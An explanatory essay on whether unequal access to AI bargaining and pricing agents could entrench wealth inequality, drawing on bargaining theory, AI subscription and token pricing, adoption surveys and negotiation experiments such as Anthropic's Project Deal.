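# Unequal access to strategic AI and the concentration of wealth

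## Strategic capability, wealth and two measures of welfare

Strategic AI is AI that helps its user do better in dealings with other people, such as negotiating a price, setting prices for customers, trading shares or fighting a lawsuit. The strongest systems cost money to run, and people with more money can run more of them. Economists and AI researchers have begun to ask whether this will widen the wealth gap and make it harder to reverse.

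A buyer values a machine at 100, and supplying it costs the seller 60. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. The sale creates a surplus of 40, which is the machine's value to the buyer minus its cost to the seller. At a price of 80, each side gains 20. If a better bargainer talks the price down to 70 for the buyer, the buyer's gain rises to 30 and the seller's falls to 10, but the surplus is still 40. If instead the seller finds a way to make the machine for 50, the surplus grows to 50. At the original price of 80, the seller keeps the extra 10 and the buyer still gains 20.

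The bargainer provides strategic capability, the ability to get better results when the outcome also depends on what others choose. The new method of manufacture provides productive capability, the ability to make more or better goods and services from the same resources, whatever rivals do.

Many uses of AI are both productive and strategic. A system that drafts a court filing in an hour instead of a week saves labour, but if the filing is also more persuasive, part of the client's gain is the opponent's loss. A system that studies a supply contract might find a delivery schedule that suits both firms better, and also find that the supplier is short of cash and will take a low price. Strategic gains often come at someone else's expense, but not always, because bargaining skill can also change the size of the surplus. If the buyer wrongly believes that the machine costs only 40 to make and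 refuses to pay more than 55, no sale takes place and the whole surplus of 40 is lost. An adviser who spots the mistake preserves that surplus by purely strategic means.

### Total welfare, relative welfare and entrenchment

Total welfare is the sum of all parties' gains, minus what they spend on competing. Relative welfare is how one party's gains compare with another's. In the example, the buyer and seller each gain 20 without the bargaining help. If the buyer pays 3 for that help, the buyer gains 27 after the fee and the seller gains 10, so total welfare falls from 40 to 37. Someone who cares only about the total will object to the 3 spent on bargaining and be indifferent to the 10 that moved from the seller to the buyer. If they care about the division, they will want to know who the buyer is and whether buyers of that kind always win.

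The two measures can also diverge across a whole economy. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a transition in which total output rises while wages fall in absolute terms for workers whom AI can replace. In this model, the taxes that would leave nobody worse off depend heavily on whether "worse off" means having less than before or having less compared with others.

A third matter is entrenchment, which means that wealth differences persist, so those who start ahead are more likely to stay ahead. Suppose one of ten families holds half of all the wealth in any given year. If it is the same family every year, wealth is entrenched. If the families draw lots each January to decide which one holds that half, wealth is not entrenched, even though the gap in any single year is the same. Dispersion is how far apart people are in wealth, and persistence is whether the same people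 stay ahead. Strategic AI could affect the two differently. A trading system that makes a few newcomers rich and ruins some old fortunes would increase dispersion and change the ranking, while an agent that wins every landlord a slightly higher rent would increase dispersion slowly and leave the ranking mostly unchanged.

### The starting distribution of wealth

Wealth in the United States is already very unequally distributed. In a July 2026 speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that the bottom half of households hold less than 3 percent of wealth, while the top 10 percent hold 59 percent and the top 0.1 percent hold 15 percent.

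Barr's figure of 59 percent for the top tenth looks too low. Barr cites the Fed's accounts of household wealth. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) reports that in those accounts the top 1 percent held 32.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and the next 9 percent held 36.4 percent, which makes about 69 percent for the top tenth. Barr was using a June release, but shares like these do not move by ten points in a few months. *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the share of the top tenth of a percent rose by half a point between the first quarter and the second. Barr's other two figures fit the accounts well, with the bottom half holding 2.3 percent and the top tenth of a percent holding 15 percent. By those shares, the average household in the top tenth of a percent, worth about $204 million, has more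 than 3,000 times the wealth of the average household in the bottom half.

On the same figures, if the top 1 percent took everything the bottom half owns, its share of wealth would rise only from 32.5 to 34.8 percent. Poorer households have almost no accumulated wealth to lose, although getting slightly worse deals on wages, rent and shopping would hurt them badly. The 49 percent of households in between own about 65 percent of the total. To change the distribution much, people with better strategic AI would have to gain at the expense of those households or capture future income, over many years.

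None of this measures whether the same households stay at the top. According to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*, staff combine national balance sheets with a household survey that runs every three years, then interpolate between surveys and forecast the quarters after the latest one. The top group in each quarter is made up of whichever households are richest in that quarter. Eric Zwick, an economist at the University of Chicago, pointed out to Osmonbekov that companies which did well ten years ago are now struggling while others "came out of nowhere", and their owners have moved up and down with them. A record share for the top 1 percent is good evidence of dispersion, but showing entrenchment would require data that follow the same households or families over time.

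### The access gap

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal. The access gap is the difference between parties in whether they have agents, how good those agents are and how many they can run. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) make this division into availability, quality and quantity in *Agentic Inequality*. They call the disparities in power and outcomes that may result "agentic inequality".

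An agent may be unavailable in a country because nobody sells one there, the law forbids it or the infrastructure to run it is absent. It may also be on sale to people who cannot use it because of price, language or skill. Sharp and colleagues also separate access to a model from access to a working agent, since an agent needs software around the model that lets it use tools and carry a task through many steps. A tenant with a good chatbot on a phone may still have nothing that can check local rents, write to the landlord and file an appeal. Use of AI is also uneven. In a Federal Reserve survey that Barr cites, 43 percent of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10 percent of those with a high school degree or less. Some of that difference may reflect choice, or jobs where AI is of little help, so it is only a rough guide to who lacks access.

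An agent's quality has several components that can vary independently: core intelligence (knowledge, reasoning and planning), speed, reliability, tool use, and disposition, meaning its behavioural tendencies. An aggressive disposition may help in a negotiation but do harm in customer service. Sharp and colleagues expect core intelligence and tool use to affect inequality most. In the machine sale, core intelligence might let an agent work out that the seller would accept 65, and tools would let it look up the seller's past prices and close the deal. Cheaper computing could narrow the gap in intelligence while the owners of databases and payment systems keep the gap in tools wide.

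Quantity is how many agents a party can run. A buyer with fifty agents can ask fifty sellers for quotes at once and use each quote to bargain with the other sellers. Research that Sharp and colleagues review finds that adding agents can improve results on complex tasks, with larger gains on harder ones, and that several modest agents can sometimes outperform a single better one. But copies of the same agent tend to produce overlapping work, and the returns from adding more then fall sharply, which can happen quite early.

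Even with equal access in all three respects, users would get unequal results. They differ in what they know about the subject, how well they supervise an agent and how well they fit it into their work. People with few alternatives may also depend on their agents more, and so be harmed more by a faulty agent or an interrupted service.

Sharp and colleagues give two reasons why agents should differ from earlier tools, which the rich also got first. Agents allow delegation at scale, and running many in parallel is closer to directing a workforce than to owning a better tool. They also compete directly, negotiating, bidding and planning against each other for their principals at machine speed.

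The second reason seems stronger. A bargaining agent's value depends on the agent it meets, so it can suddenly lose value without changing. A spreadsheet, by contrast, remains just as useful for a small shop's accounts when the chain store across the road buys a better one. Early experiments in which unequal agents bargain do find losses for the side with the weaker agent. Delegation at scale is less new, since anyone with enough money could already hire many lawyers and analysts. Agents lower the price, which can help both those who already had experts and those who had none. A firm with twenty lawyers can now have the equivalent of two thousand, and a tenant who never had a lawyer can have something like a first one. Sharp and colleagues accept this, and write that widely accessible agents could reduce existing disadvantages by doing work that used to require costly experts. *The Agentic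 Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether inequality between agents is more troubling than existing inequalities, and adds that agents could weaken online platforms' hold over their users.

### The entrenchment argument

The worry about lasting advantage takes its most compact form in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which describes a feedback loop. Economic advantage buys superior agents, the agents extract further economic rents (income beyond what it would take to keep someone supplying the good or service), and the rents entrench privilege. Taken apart, the argument needs four claims:

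1. Money buys better strategic AI. Wealthier people and firms get agents that are more available, more capable or more numerous, and the difference matters in actual dealings.

2. Better strategic AI wins gains from others. Its users get a larger share of the surplus, and do not merely share in a larger total.

3. The gains compound. Winners save and reinvest what they win, and the larger fortune earns more in its turn.

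4. The advantage lasts. Rivals do not catch up before the gains have added up to much, or the early winners keep what they won after rivals have caught up.

Each claim is a matter of degree, and weakness in one weakens the rest. A large bargaining advantage would have little effect on the distribution of wealth if everyone else could match it within three months, while a small one that lasted for thirty years might have a large effect. The claims also need different kinds of evidence. Laboratory bargaining experiments can test the second but provide almost no evidence on the fourth. The third is the least controversial in general form, since wealth compounds whenever its owners reinvest the returns, as Barr notes, and people who already own appreciating assets often grow richer relative to people who live on wages. It is much less clear that the gains from strategic AI are large enough, compared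 with ordinary investment returns, for their compounding to matter.

The whole argument can hold even if total welfare rises. If agents secure many deals that would otherwise have failed, everyone may end up richer, but the wealthy may still gain more than others.

AI can also lead to inequality in two other ways, which are easy to confuse with this one because all three could operate at the same time. The first is job loss. A translator whose employer replaces her with a model loses her wages however good her own AI agent is. How workers fare here depends on their role in production, and the groups in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* reflect this: workers whom AI replaces, workers whom it makes more productive, and workers who build it.

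The second route is owning shares in AI firms, which can pay a shareholder who has never used an agent. It probably explains more of the recent rise at the top than strategic AI does. Osmonbekov found that the wealthiest 0.1% hold more than half of their assets in stocks and mutual funds. AI and technology companies have driven much of the stock market's rise. But the Fed's method assumes that every wealth group holds the same mix of stocks, so the accounts can't be used to determine who owns the AI companies.

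If a landlord's AI agent negotiates better than the tenant's, the landlord gains through the access route alone, even if neither of them has lost a job or owns a share in anything. In a similar case, Barr suggests that workers who use the most advanced and expensive models might win out over those who use baseline ones. Those workers also have unequal access, but mostly to productive capability, so the better-equipped worker gets more done and earns more for it. The tenant loses because the landlord's agent is better than the tenant's own, and giving them both a better agent would not necessarily lower the rent.

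## How money turns into better strategic AI

The entrenchment argument starts from the claim that money buys better strategic AI. A buyer can spend on a more expensive subscription, more computing for one problem, more agents, data and staff, or getting a model before rivals do. An extra dollar adds far more capability when spent on some of these than on others, and for one of them, spending more can make results worse.

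### Subscriptions and token prices

Individuals usually pay for AI by the month. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers individuals a free plan and three paid ones. Pro costs $17 a month, according to 智东西's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额* (2026), and Max costs $100 and Ultra $200, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026).

Only paying users can hand off and schedule tasks, according to Anthropic's list of features. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable general model as available on Pro and every plan above it. A tenant who pays $17 a month for Pro therefore gets something close to a working agent instead of a chatbot, and it runs on the same model that a $200 subscriber uses.

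Above Claude's Pro plan, money mostly buys more usage. 梦瑶 (2026) reported in *Claude宣布取消5小时限制* that Ultra costs about twelve times as much as Pro and gives ten times the weekly usage. Heavy users therefore get no bulk discount. OpenAI's ChatGPT has similar tiers, with a Plus plan at $20 and Pro plans at what appear to be $100, $200 and $500. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, O'Malley (2026) describes using up the Plus allowance, after which ChatGPT refused queries for hours or even days. The $100 plan would have given five times as many tokens, but O'Malley would have had to give up other things to pay for it. If a tenant and a landlord used the same model in a dispute, the tenant's agent might use up its weekly allowance and stop halfway through.

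Firms and developers more often pay by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that this is 20 percent less than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and twice the price of Anthropic's own Opus 5.5. A fast mode doubles both rates and produces text up to two and a half times as quickly. The extra speed could matter in an auction but hardly in a lease negotiation.

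At these rates, using Fable 5.2 for a single negotiation costs $2.40 if the agent reads 200,000 tokens of contracts and emails and writes 20,000 tokens of analysis and replies. A person in a rich country therefore doesn't need to be wealthy to use the best public model on one important purchase.

Elsewhere the same prices are high relative to income. *Artificial Intelligence for the few* takes an affordability target for broadband, 2 percent of national income per head, and applies it to ChatGPT plans at $20 and $200 a month. The $20 plan meets the target in only a handful of wealthy countries, and the $200 plan meets it in none. In Uganda, Tanzania, Pakistan and Haiti, a year of the $200 plan costs more than the average annual income. Applied to individual incomes in the United States, the 2 percent target requires $12,000 a year for the $20 plan and $120,000 for the $200 plan, so only the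 top fifth of earners can afford the $200 plan and the bottom tenth can afford neither. The test is harsh for a product with a free version, but it shows how much the burden of a uniform dollar price varies with income.

### More computing on one problem

Inference compute is the computing power used to run a model rather than train it. A model can use more tokens to work through a problem before it answers, and the user pays for the extra tokens. O'Malley expects the amount of intelligence people can apply to a task to rise smoothly with how much they can afford. Anthropic has published both scores and costs for some of its effort settings, which allows a rough check.

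FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the company Cognition, measures whether a model's software patches are good enough to merge into real open-source projects. At the High setting, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 a task, as Franzen reports from Anthropic's figures. At Max, it averaged $44.70, more than six times as much, but scored lower than at the intermediate Xhigh setting, where it reached 49.1 percent. Opus 5.5, which is cheaper per token, scored 45.5 percent at its highest setting, nearly the same as Fable at High, but it used so many more tokens that each task cost $12.82.

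Going from High to Xhigh gained three or four points, and going from Xhigh to Max lost some of them. A rich user who picked Max because it was the most expensive setting would have paid more for worse work than a user who picked Xhigh.

Coding is a productive task, and results might differ for bargaining. The published test closest to a strategic task is Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 originally listed max effort as the model's best setting, but the company corrected this to high effort two days later. Two tests of two related models don't establish a general rule, but they are evidence against the idea that whoever spends the most on thinking will always think best.

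Returns may also flatten sooner in strategic work. Extra computing helps most when the user can tell a good answer from a bad one, because the model can then make many attempts and keep the best. A programmer can run tests on a patch, but a negotiator usually cannot try an opening offer on the real seller, see how it goes and start again.

Sharp and colleagues expect premium tiers to offer stronger reasoning and faster responses, but say a lower tier may be good enough for most uses where further improvements bring diminishing gains. That is more reassuring for productive work than for strategic work, because a slightly worse spreadsheet formula usually does little harm, while a slight disadvantage in a lawsuit or an auction can decide who gets everything.

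### Many agents at once

Anthropic reports that in its testing Fable 5.2 could coordinate hundreds of subagents, and even more than a thousand. The cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. If each agent used $2.40 of tokens, as in the example above, a thousand would cost $2,400. A corporation can easily afford that, but it is a month's wages for many workers.

Copies of the same agent overlap in what they contribute, so the benefit of adding agents depends on how much they differ. In research that Sharp and colleagues review, groups that mixed models, instructions and tools sometimes outperformed larger groups of near-identical agents. A party with a modest budget and a varied group of agents might therefore do better than a rival that buys many more copies of one agent.

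Collecting price quotes is a simple case in which the agents don't overlap, since each one can approach a different seller. Suppose that sellers of the machine from the earlier example quote prices spread evenly between 60 and 100, and that the buyer takes the lowest. With *n* independent quotes, the expected lowest price is

60 + 40 / (*n* + 1).

The expected price is 80 with one quote, 68 with four, 64 with nine and 60.80 with forty-nine. The *n*th quote lowers the expected price by 40 / (*n*(*n* + 1)), an amount that shrinks quickly as *n* grows. A sensible buyer stops asking when the next quote would save less than it costs.

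The number of quotes worth collecting depends on the size of the purchase. A buyer of a hundred machines saves a hundred times as much from each price reduction as a buyer of one, and so has reason to collect many more quotes. The table compares a small and a large buyer, first when a person collects quotes at a cost of 10 each, then when an agent does it for 0.50 each.

| Cost of one quote | Buyer of 1 machine | Buyer of 100 machines |
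|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 quote, expected price 80 | 19 quotes, expected price 62 each |
| 0.50 | 8 quotes, expected price 64.44 | 88 quotes, expected price 60.45 each |

The large buyer gets the better price in both rows, and diminishing returns don't remove this lead, because a buyer with more at stake finds it worthwhile to keep searching for longer. But cheap agents shrink the gap in price from 18 to about 4. The small buyer had far more to gain from them, because it had previously been worth asking only one seller. The example leaves out how sellers would respond to the extra searching, and it assumes that both buyers have agents. If only the large buyer had them, the gap would widen from 18 to nearly 20.

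The size of the stake also matters on the other routes. Spending an extra $38 on one more attempt at a problem makes no sense in a dispute over a $50 deposit, but is easy to justify in one over a $10 million contract.

### Data, tools and staff

Two parties can run the same model at the same setting and still have unequal agents, because one agent has more information. A landlord with records of five thousand past lettings can give an agent evidence of how long similar applicants usually hold out before accepting the asking rent, while the applicant's agent has to work from public listings.

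Much of this information has no market price because its owner would rather use it than sell it. Sharp and colleagues describe a loop in which a dominant firm's private data improve its agents, the better agents attract more customers, and the customers generate more data. They also point to gatekeepers, such as cloud providers, software platforms and financial institutions, that control what agents can connect to. Additional data bring diminishing returns as well, so the five-thousandth letting record adds less than the fiftieth. But a single private fact, such as knowing that a supplier is about to run out of cash, can still be worth a great deal.

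Free access to the model would not close this gap. When a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, users still need computers to run it and engineers to adapt it, and better-resourced organisations have more of both. Firms that rent a model over the internet avoid those costs, but they may be unable to tailor it to their own data and have little control over when the provider changes it.

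Staff are probably the most expensive input for most firms. *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley's economists put median pay in the occupations most exposed to AI at $97,000. One such salary would cover forty Ultra subscriptions. It pays for someone who decides which deals to hand to agents, connects the agents to the right records and notices when they are wrong. This work requires skill at instructing agents, though Sharp and colleagues expect specialised technical skill to matter less as interfaces improve.

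Sharp and colleagues cite an experiment by Otis and colleagues that bears on the value of such judgement. The researchers gave small-business owners in Kenya equal access to an AI business adviser. Owners whose businesses had been doing well tended to gain from the advice, while those whose businesses had been struggling tended to do worse.

Other experiments have found the opposite pattern. In one that Barr describes, college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses, and AI cut the average time by 40 percent and raised quality by 18 percent. Those who had done worst without AI improved most. The results may differ because the professionals received well-defined assignments, while the Kenyan owners had to decide what to ask and which suggestions to follow. Strategic problems look more like the Kenyan owners' situation. A tenant has to recognise that the rent is negotiable before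 an agent can help, and then judge whether its advice to threaten to move out is sound.

### Early and restricted access

Some models are not available to everyone who can pay for them. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and they cost the same per token. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology allow it to offer Fable to all users. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

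The company says it wants to prevent misuse. It considers the model capable of helping someone mount wide-reaching cyberattacks or build biological weapons, so an older, weaker model often answers when a Fable user asks about such subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the company had already divided the previous version in the same way in September.

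Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28, 2026 and at first gave access to selected cybersecurity defenders. Carbon was still in limited release on November 9, according to Franzen, and most developers who wanted a Gemini 4 model had to use another version, Argon.

The division between Fable and Mythos should make little difference to bargaining or pricing, because the safeguards cover other subjects. Anthropic reports nearly equal scores for the two versions on one test of scientific research, 74.6 percent for Fable and 75.3 percent for Mythos. Carbon's limited release matters more for strategic uses. Carbon scored 53.9 percent on a test of business workflows, compared with Fable's 51.4 percent, while ordinary firms could not yet use it. For at least twelve days, some of the organisations in Google's programme had a model that was better at one kind of office work than any on general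 sale.

Organisations get this sort of access by doing the right kind of work and passing a check, rather than by paying for it directly. Large and established organisations probably qualify more easily. An Ultra subscription buys a milder form of early access, with priority for new models and features. The value of a head start depends on how long it lasts.

### Who uses and pays for AI

The Federal Reserve survey that Barr cites showed that AI use rises steeply with education, and other studies find that it also rises with income. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) tracks visits to ChatGPT on home computers in the United States, which leaves out use on phones and at work. It finds that adoption generally rises with income, though not at every step. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) finds a sharp divide by education among Korean workers and a positive link with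 income. It suggests that the link with income arises because high earners are concentrated in office jobs where AI is most useful.

One large survey seems to contradict this. Alexander Bick and three colleagues asked nearly 14,000 American workers which tasks they used AI for. Lichtenberg reports that they found age, education and occupation predicted little about whether a person used AI, compared with whether that person had already spent time experimenting with it. Conventional measures of exposure predicted that 61 percent of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 16.8 percent did, because privacy rules and the consequences of errors made them cautious. The finding is good evidence against inferring AI use from a job title, but weaker evidence that class doesn't matter, because experimenting with AI is already a form of using it, and people with free time and a computer at work have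 more chances to experiment.

Payment records measure the access gap more closely, because paid plans offer better models and higher limits. Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026) reports that about 3 percent of the bank's customer households pay for AI, with a median payment of $20. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* gives a figure of about 2 percent of American households, based on another bank's data. About 7 percent of Bank of America's paying households spent more than $100, or roughly one in five hundred of its customer households. Households earning over $125,000 were the most likely to pay, but median spending was growing fastest among those earning between $75,000 and $125,000.

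Consumer Edge, a firm that analyses card transactions, found that about 5 percent of cardholders earning $150,000 or more were paying for AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from about 2.5 percent a year earlier. In the lowest income group, the share rose from about 1.1 percent to 2.4 percent. The gap between the two groups grew from 1.4 percentage points to 2.6, but paid use roughly doubled in every income group, and the highest earners were slightly more than twice as likely to pay in both years. While so few people pay, the gap in percentage points can grow quickly with hardly any change in relative access.

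People on different incomes also use different services. Epoch AI, a research group, surveyed American adults with the polling company Ipsos in March and April 2026. Among weekly users of Claude, 79.8 percent lived in households with incomes of $100,000 or more, compared with 60.3 percent of ChatGPT users, 36.5 percent of Meta AI users and about half of all adults. The Claude figure is based on only 201 people. Among high earners, only 6 percent used Claude, while 37 percent used ChatGPT and 44 percent used no AI at all, according to The Decoder's report on the same survey.

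None of these sources links a household's wealth to the quality of the AI model it uses. They measure income, but a retired homeowner may have a low income and a large fortune. They also record which service people use, but one ChatGPT user may be on the free plan while another pays $500 a month. The card data leave out spending by employers and businesses, which is a serious gap because wealthy people do much of their bargaining, trading and litigation through firms and advisers.

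The evidence indicates that richer and better-educated people are more likely to use AI and to pay for it, but access to AI in general has so far not been limited to the rich. In a November 2026 speech reported in IANS's *US* (2026), Barr said that competition among AI companies had kept access relatively broad.

### Whether AI lets money buy talent

Money has often been a poor way to acquire talent. Exceptional people are rare, many of them care more about a particular project than about pay, and employers who lack expertise in a field struggle to recognise them. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin was better funded for most of its history, yet SpaceX is well ahead.

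One argument holds that three limits on using money to buy talent would disappear if AI could do nearly all the work people are now paid for. Anyone who could afford the computers could run thousands of copies of the best engineer or lawyer. Once a few buyers had found the best system, others could buy the same one without needing an eye for talent. The system would also have no vocation drawing it to another employer. Owners of capital could then buy results in any field, while people without capital could no longer overtake the rich by being unusually good at something, as some do now.

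One objection is that the same AI gives talent to people who have no money. Barr argues that AI "may democratize capability itself" by giving millions of people tutoring, coaching and programming help that once required wealth or connections. Current prices support him, since $17 a month buys the same model as $200. The table of quotes also supports him, because the small buyer gains most when the cost of searching falls.

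Both sides can accept that AI makes talent cheap, but they disagree about what then decides the outcome. If everyone has an excellent negotiator, the advantage goes to whoever has more of what is still scarce, such as computing power, private data and the ability to walk away from a deal. If extra computing power adds little beyond a certain point, as on FrontierCode, the reply is strong and a cheap plan gives its user most of the benefit. The argument is stronger where a rich party can spread agents across many separate deals, because an agent negotiating over one flat doesn't duplicate the work of an agent negotiating over another. Someone who owns a thousand flats can use an expert agent for every lease, which no landlord could have afforded when the experts were people.

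Buying AI well also takes more judgement than the argument implies. Anthropic itself recommends the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday work, and the most expensive setting of its best model did worse than the next one down. A rich buyer without that judgement can waste a lot of money, much as a rich employer can hire the wrong people.

Its premise, that AI can do nearly all paid work, does not yet hold. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, so the model still falls short on most of them. Fable 5.1, released about two months earlier, scored 17.9 percent.

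## Bargaining between unequal agents

The second claim in the entrenchment argument is that people with better strategic AI gain at other people's expense. Bargaining over a single price is the simplest test of this claim, because whatever one side gains, the other loses. But the price also depends on factors other than skill, and wealth affects some of them even without AI.

### What decides the split

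In the machine sale from the first section, the buyer values the machine at 100, the seller's cost is 60 and the surplus is 40. Economists often describe the division with the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. A later version gives the buyer a bargaining weight β between 0 and 1 and the seller the remaining 1 − β. If *b* is the buyer's gain and *s* is the seller's, the two sides settle on the price that maximises

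*b*^β × *s*^(1 − β), where *b* + *s* = 40.

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives β / *b* = (1 − β) / (40 − *b*), so *b* = 40β. Each side's share of the surplus equals its weight. With equal weights, both gain 20 and the price is 80. If a better agent raises the seller's weight to 0.6, the seller gains 24, the buyer gains 16 and the price is 84.

The weight describes an outcome without explaining it. One explanation is patience. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, the two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay shrinks what a deal is worth to them. Let δ be the fraction of the value that a side keeps after one round. The side that makes the first offer then gets a share of

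(1 − δ of the other side) / (1 − δ of one side × δ of the other).

If each round of delay leaves the buyer with 0.9 of the value and the seller with only 0.4, a buyer who makes the first offer gets 0.6 / 0.64, or about 94 percent of the surplus. Even if neither side uses an AI agent, a landlord with savings has the advantage over a tenant whose lease ends on Friday, because the landlord can leave the flat empty for a month and the tenant needs a new lease by then.

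An agent that finds a good second offer can help a buyer more than one that argues well. Suppose another seller offers the same machine at 85. The buyer now gains 15 even if the talks fail, which leaves 25 to divide. With equal weights, the buyer gets 15 + 12.5 = 27.5, at a price of 72.50. Without the second offer, raising the buyer's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 would give the buyer only 24.

### Failed deals

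All of this assumes the two sides reach a deal. Suppose equal agents close 95 percent of deals and split the surplus evenly, so each side expects 0.95 × 20 = 19. A tougher seller's agent takes 60 percent of the surplus but drives some buyers away, so only 80 percent of deals close.

| | Deals that close | Seller expects | Buyer expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal agents | 95% | 19 | 19 | 38 |
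| Tougher seller | 80% | 19.2 | 12.8 | 32 |

The seller gains 0.2 by being tougher, and the buyer loses 6.2. Toughness benefits the seller as long as more than about 79 percent of deals close, so a seller can have good reason to use an agent that destroys a lot of surplus.

Deals fail mainly because each side knows things that the other doesn't. Suppose the machine is worth 60 to the seller, who knows only that the buyer values it at either 100 or 70, with equal chances, and who makes one final offer. At a price of 70, every buyer accepts and the seller gains 10. At a price just under 100, only half of them accept, but the seller gains almost 40 from each sale, or almost 20 per offer on average. The seller therefore asks for the high price and loses every buyer who values the machine at 70, although each of those sales would have created a surplus of 10. These buyers can't get a lower price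 by truthfully saying that the machine is worth only 70 to them, because buyers who value it at 100 would say the same thing.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if both sides have private valuations and neither can be sure that a surplus exists, no bargaining procedure completes every worthwhile sale unless an outsider subsidises it or someone has to take part at an expected loss. In the textbook case, the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to lie anywhere between, say, 60 and 100. Even the best procedure completes a sale only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 10, and it secures about 84 percent of the possible surplus.

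Better agents could change this in either direction. A seller's agent that can tell the two kinds of buyer apart will offer the second kind a lower price and recover those lost sales. It will also take nearly all the surplus from both kinds, as a shop with personalised prices would.

In laboratory tests, current models seldom walk away from a feasible deal. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models negotiate prices with a simulated opponent whose limits they could not see. Twelve closed more than 93 percent of the deals in which a surplus existed, and the exception, GPT-4o-mini, was an old, small model. The five models in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) closed at least 97.5 percent of deals, even when only one side had private information.

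On that evidence, the tougher seller in the table is not typical of today's agents. But a negotiator that closes every deal may be giving too much away. In TERMS-Bench, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, closed 99.9 percent of its feasible deals and captured 52 percent of the surplus. Claude Opus 4.6 closed almost as many, 99.3 percent, and captured 69 percent. On a surplus of 40, Doubao would gain about 21 and Claude about 28.

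With all five models in *Used Car Salesbots?*, the better-informed side got less of the surplus, though standard theory predicts that it gets more. The side without the private information took well over half, whether it was the buyer or the seller. Perhaps the informed agents gave away what they knew. If so, a landlord's records of past lettings would help an AI agent less than they would help a good human negotiator, at least until developers train agents to keep secrets.

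Delegating to agents can also increase the total surplus. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played three-player bargaining games with AI as an adviser, a coach, or a delegate that could act for them. Groups created the most surplus when they could delegate, although people preferred the adviser, which left them more control.

### Project Deal

The most realistic test of unequal agents took place in Anthropic's San Francisco office in December 2025. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees with $100 each to spend let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices and in what style, and the answers went into their agent's instructions. The agents then advertised and haggled on the office's messaging system, and nobody could step in. Afterwards the employees brought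 in the goods and exchanged them.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. Participants exchanged goods based on the deals in just one market, and they learned which one after they had filled in a survey. In that market, which was all-Opus, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

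Because models were assigned at random, differences in results are good evidence about the models. The same person might sell the same bicycle, with the same instructions, through Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. The *p*-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the two models were equally good.

| Result | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | *p*-value |
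|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The average price was $20.05, so the price effects are 13 and 12 percent. The same seller sold a broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and for $38 when Haiku was. The advantage came from having a better agent than the other side. If both sides upgrade from Haiku to Opus, the two price effects almost cancel, and the average price rises by 23 cents.

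Anthropic also reports that prices averaged $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, against $18.63 when both agents were Opus. The effects estimated in the table are much smaller, but they are better evidence because they compare prices for the same item, while these averages cover different items. The table's estimates could still overstate the advantage if Opus agents were better at picking good opportunities.

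Opus users got better prices and also closed more deals, unlike the tougher seller in the earlier example. In the mixed markets, Opus agents took part in deals 427 times and Haiku agents 301 times, based on figures that the blogger dgallitelli reproduces from the study's technical appendix. If random assignment split the participants evenly, that is about 6.2 deals per person with Opus and 4.4 with Haiku. Some of the extra deals probably came at the expense of Haiku users. For example, if an Opus agent buys a lamp before a Haiku agent that also wanted it, the total number of sales stays the same.

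The two mixed markets closed an average of 182 deals, 13 percent fewer than the average of 209 in the two all-Opus markets. But one all-Opus market closed 186 deals and the other 232, so with only two markets of each kind, the difference could easily be luck. The mixed markets also had weaker agents on average, which alone could have reduced sales even if inequality between agents did no harm.

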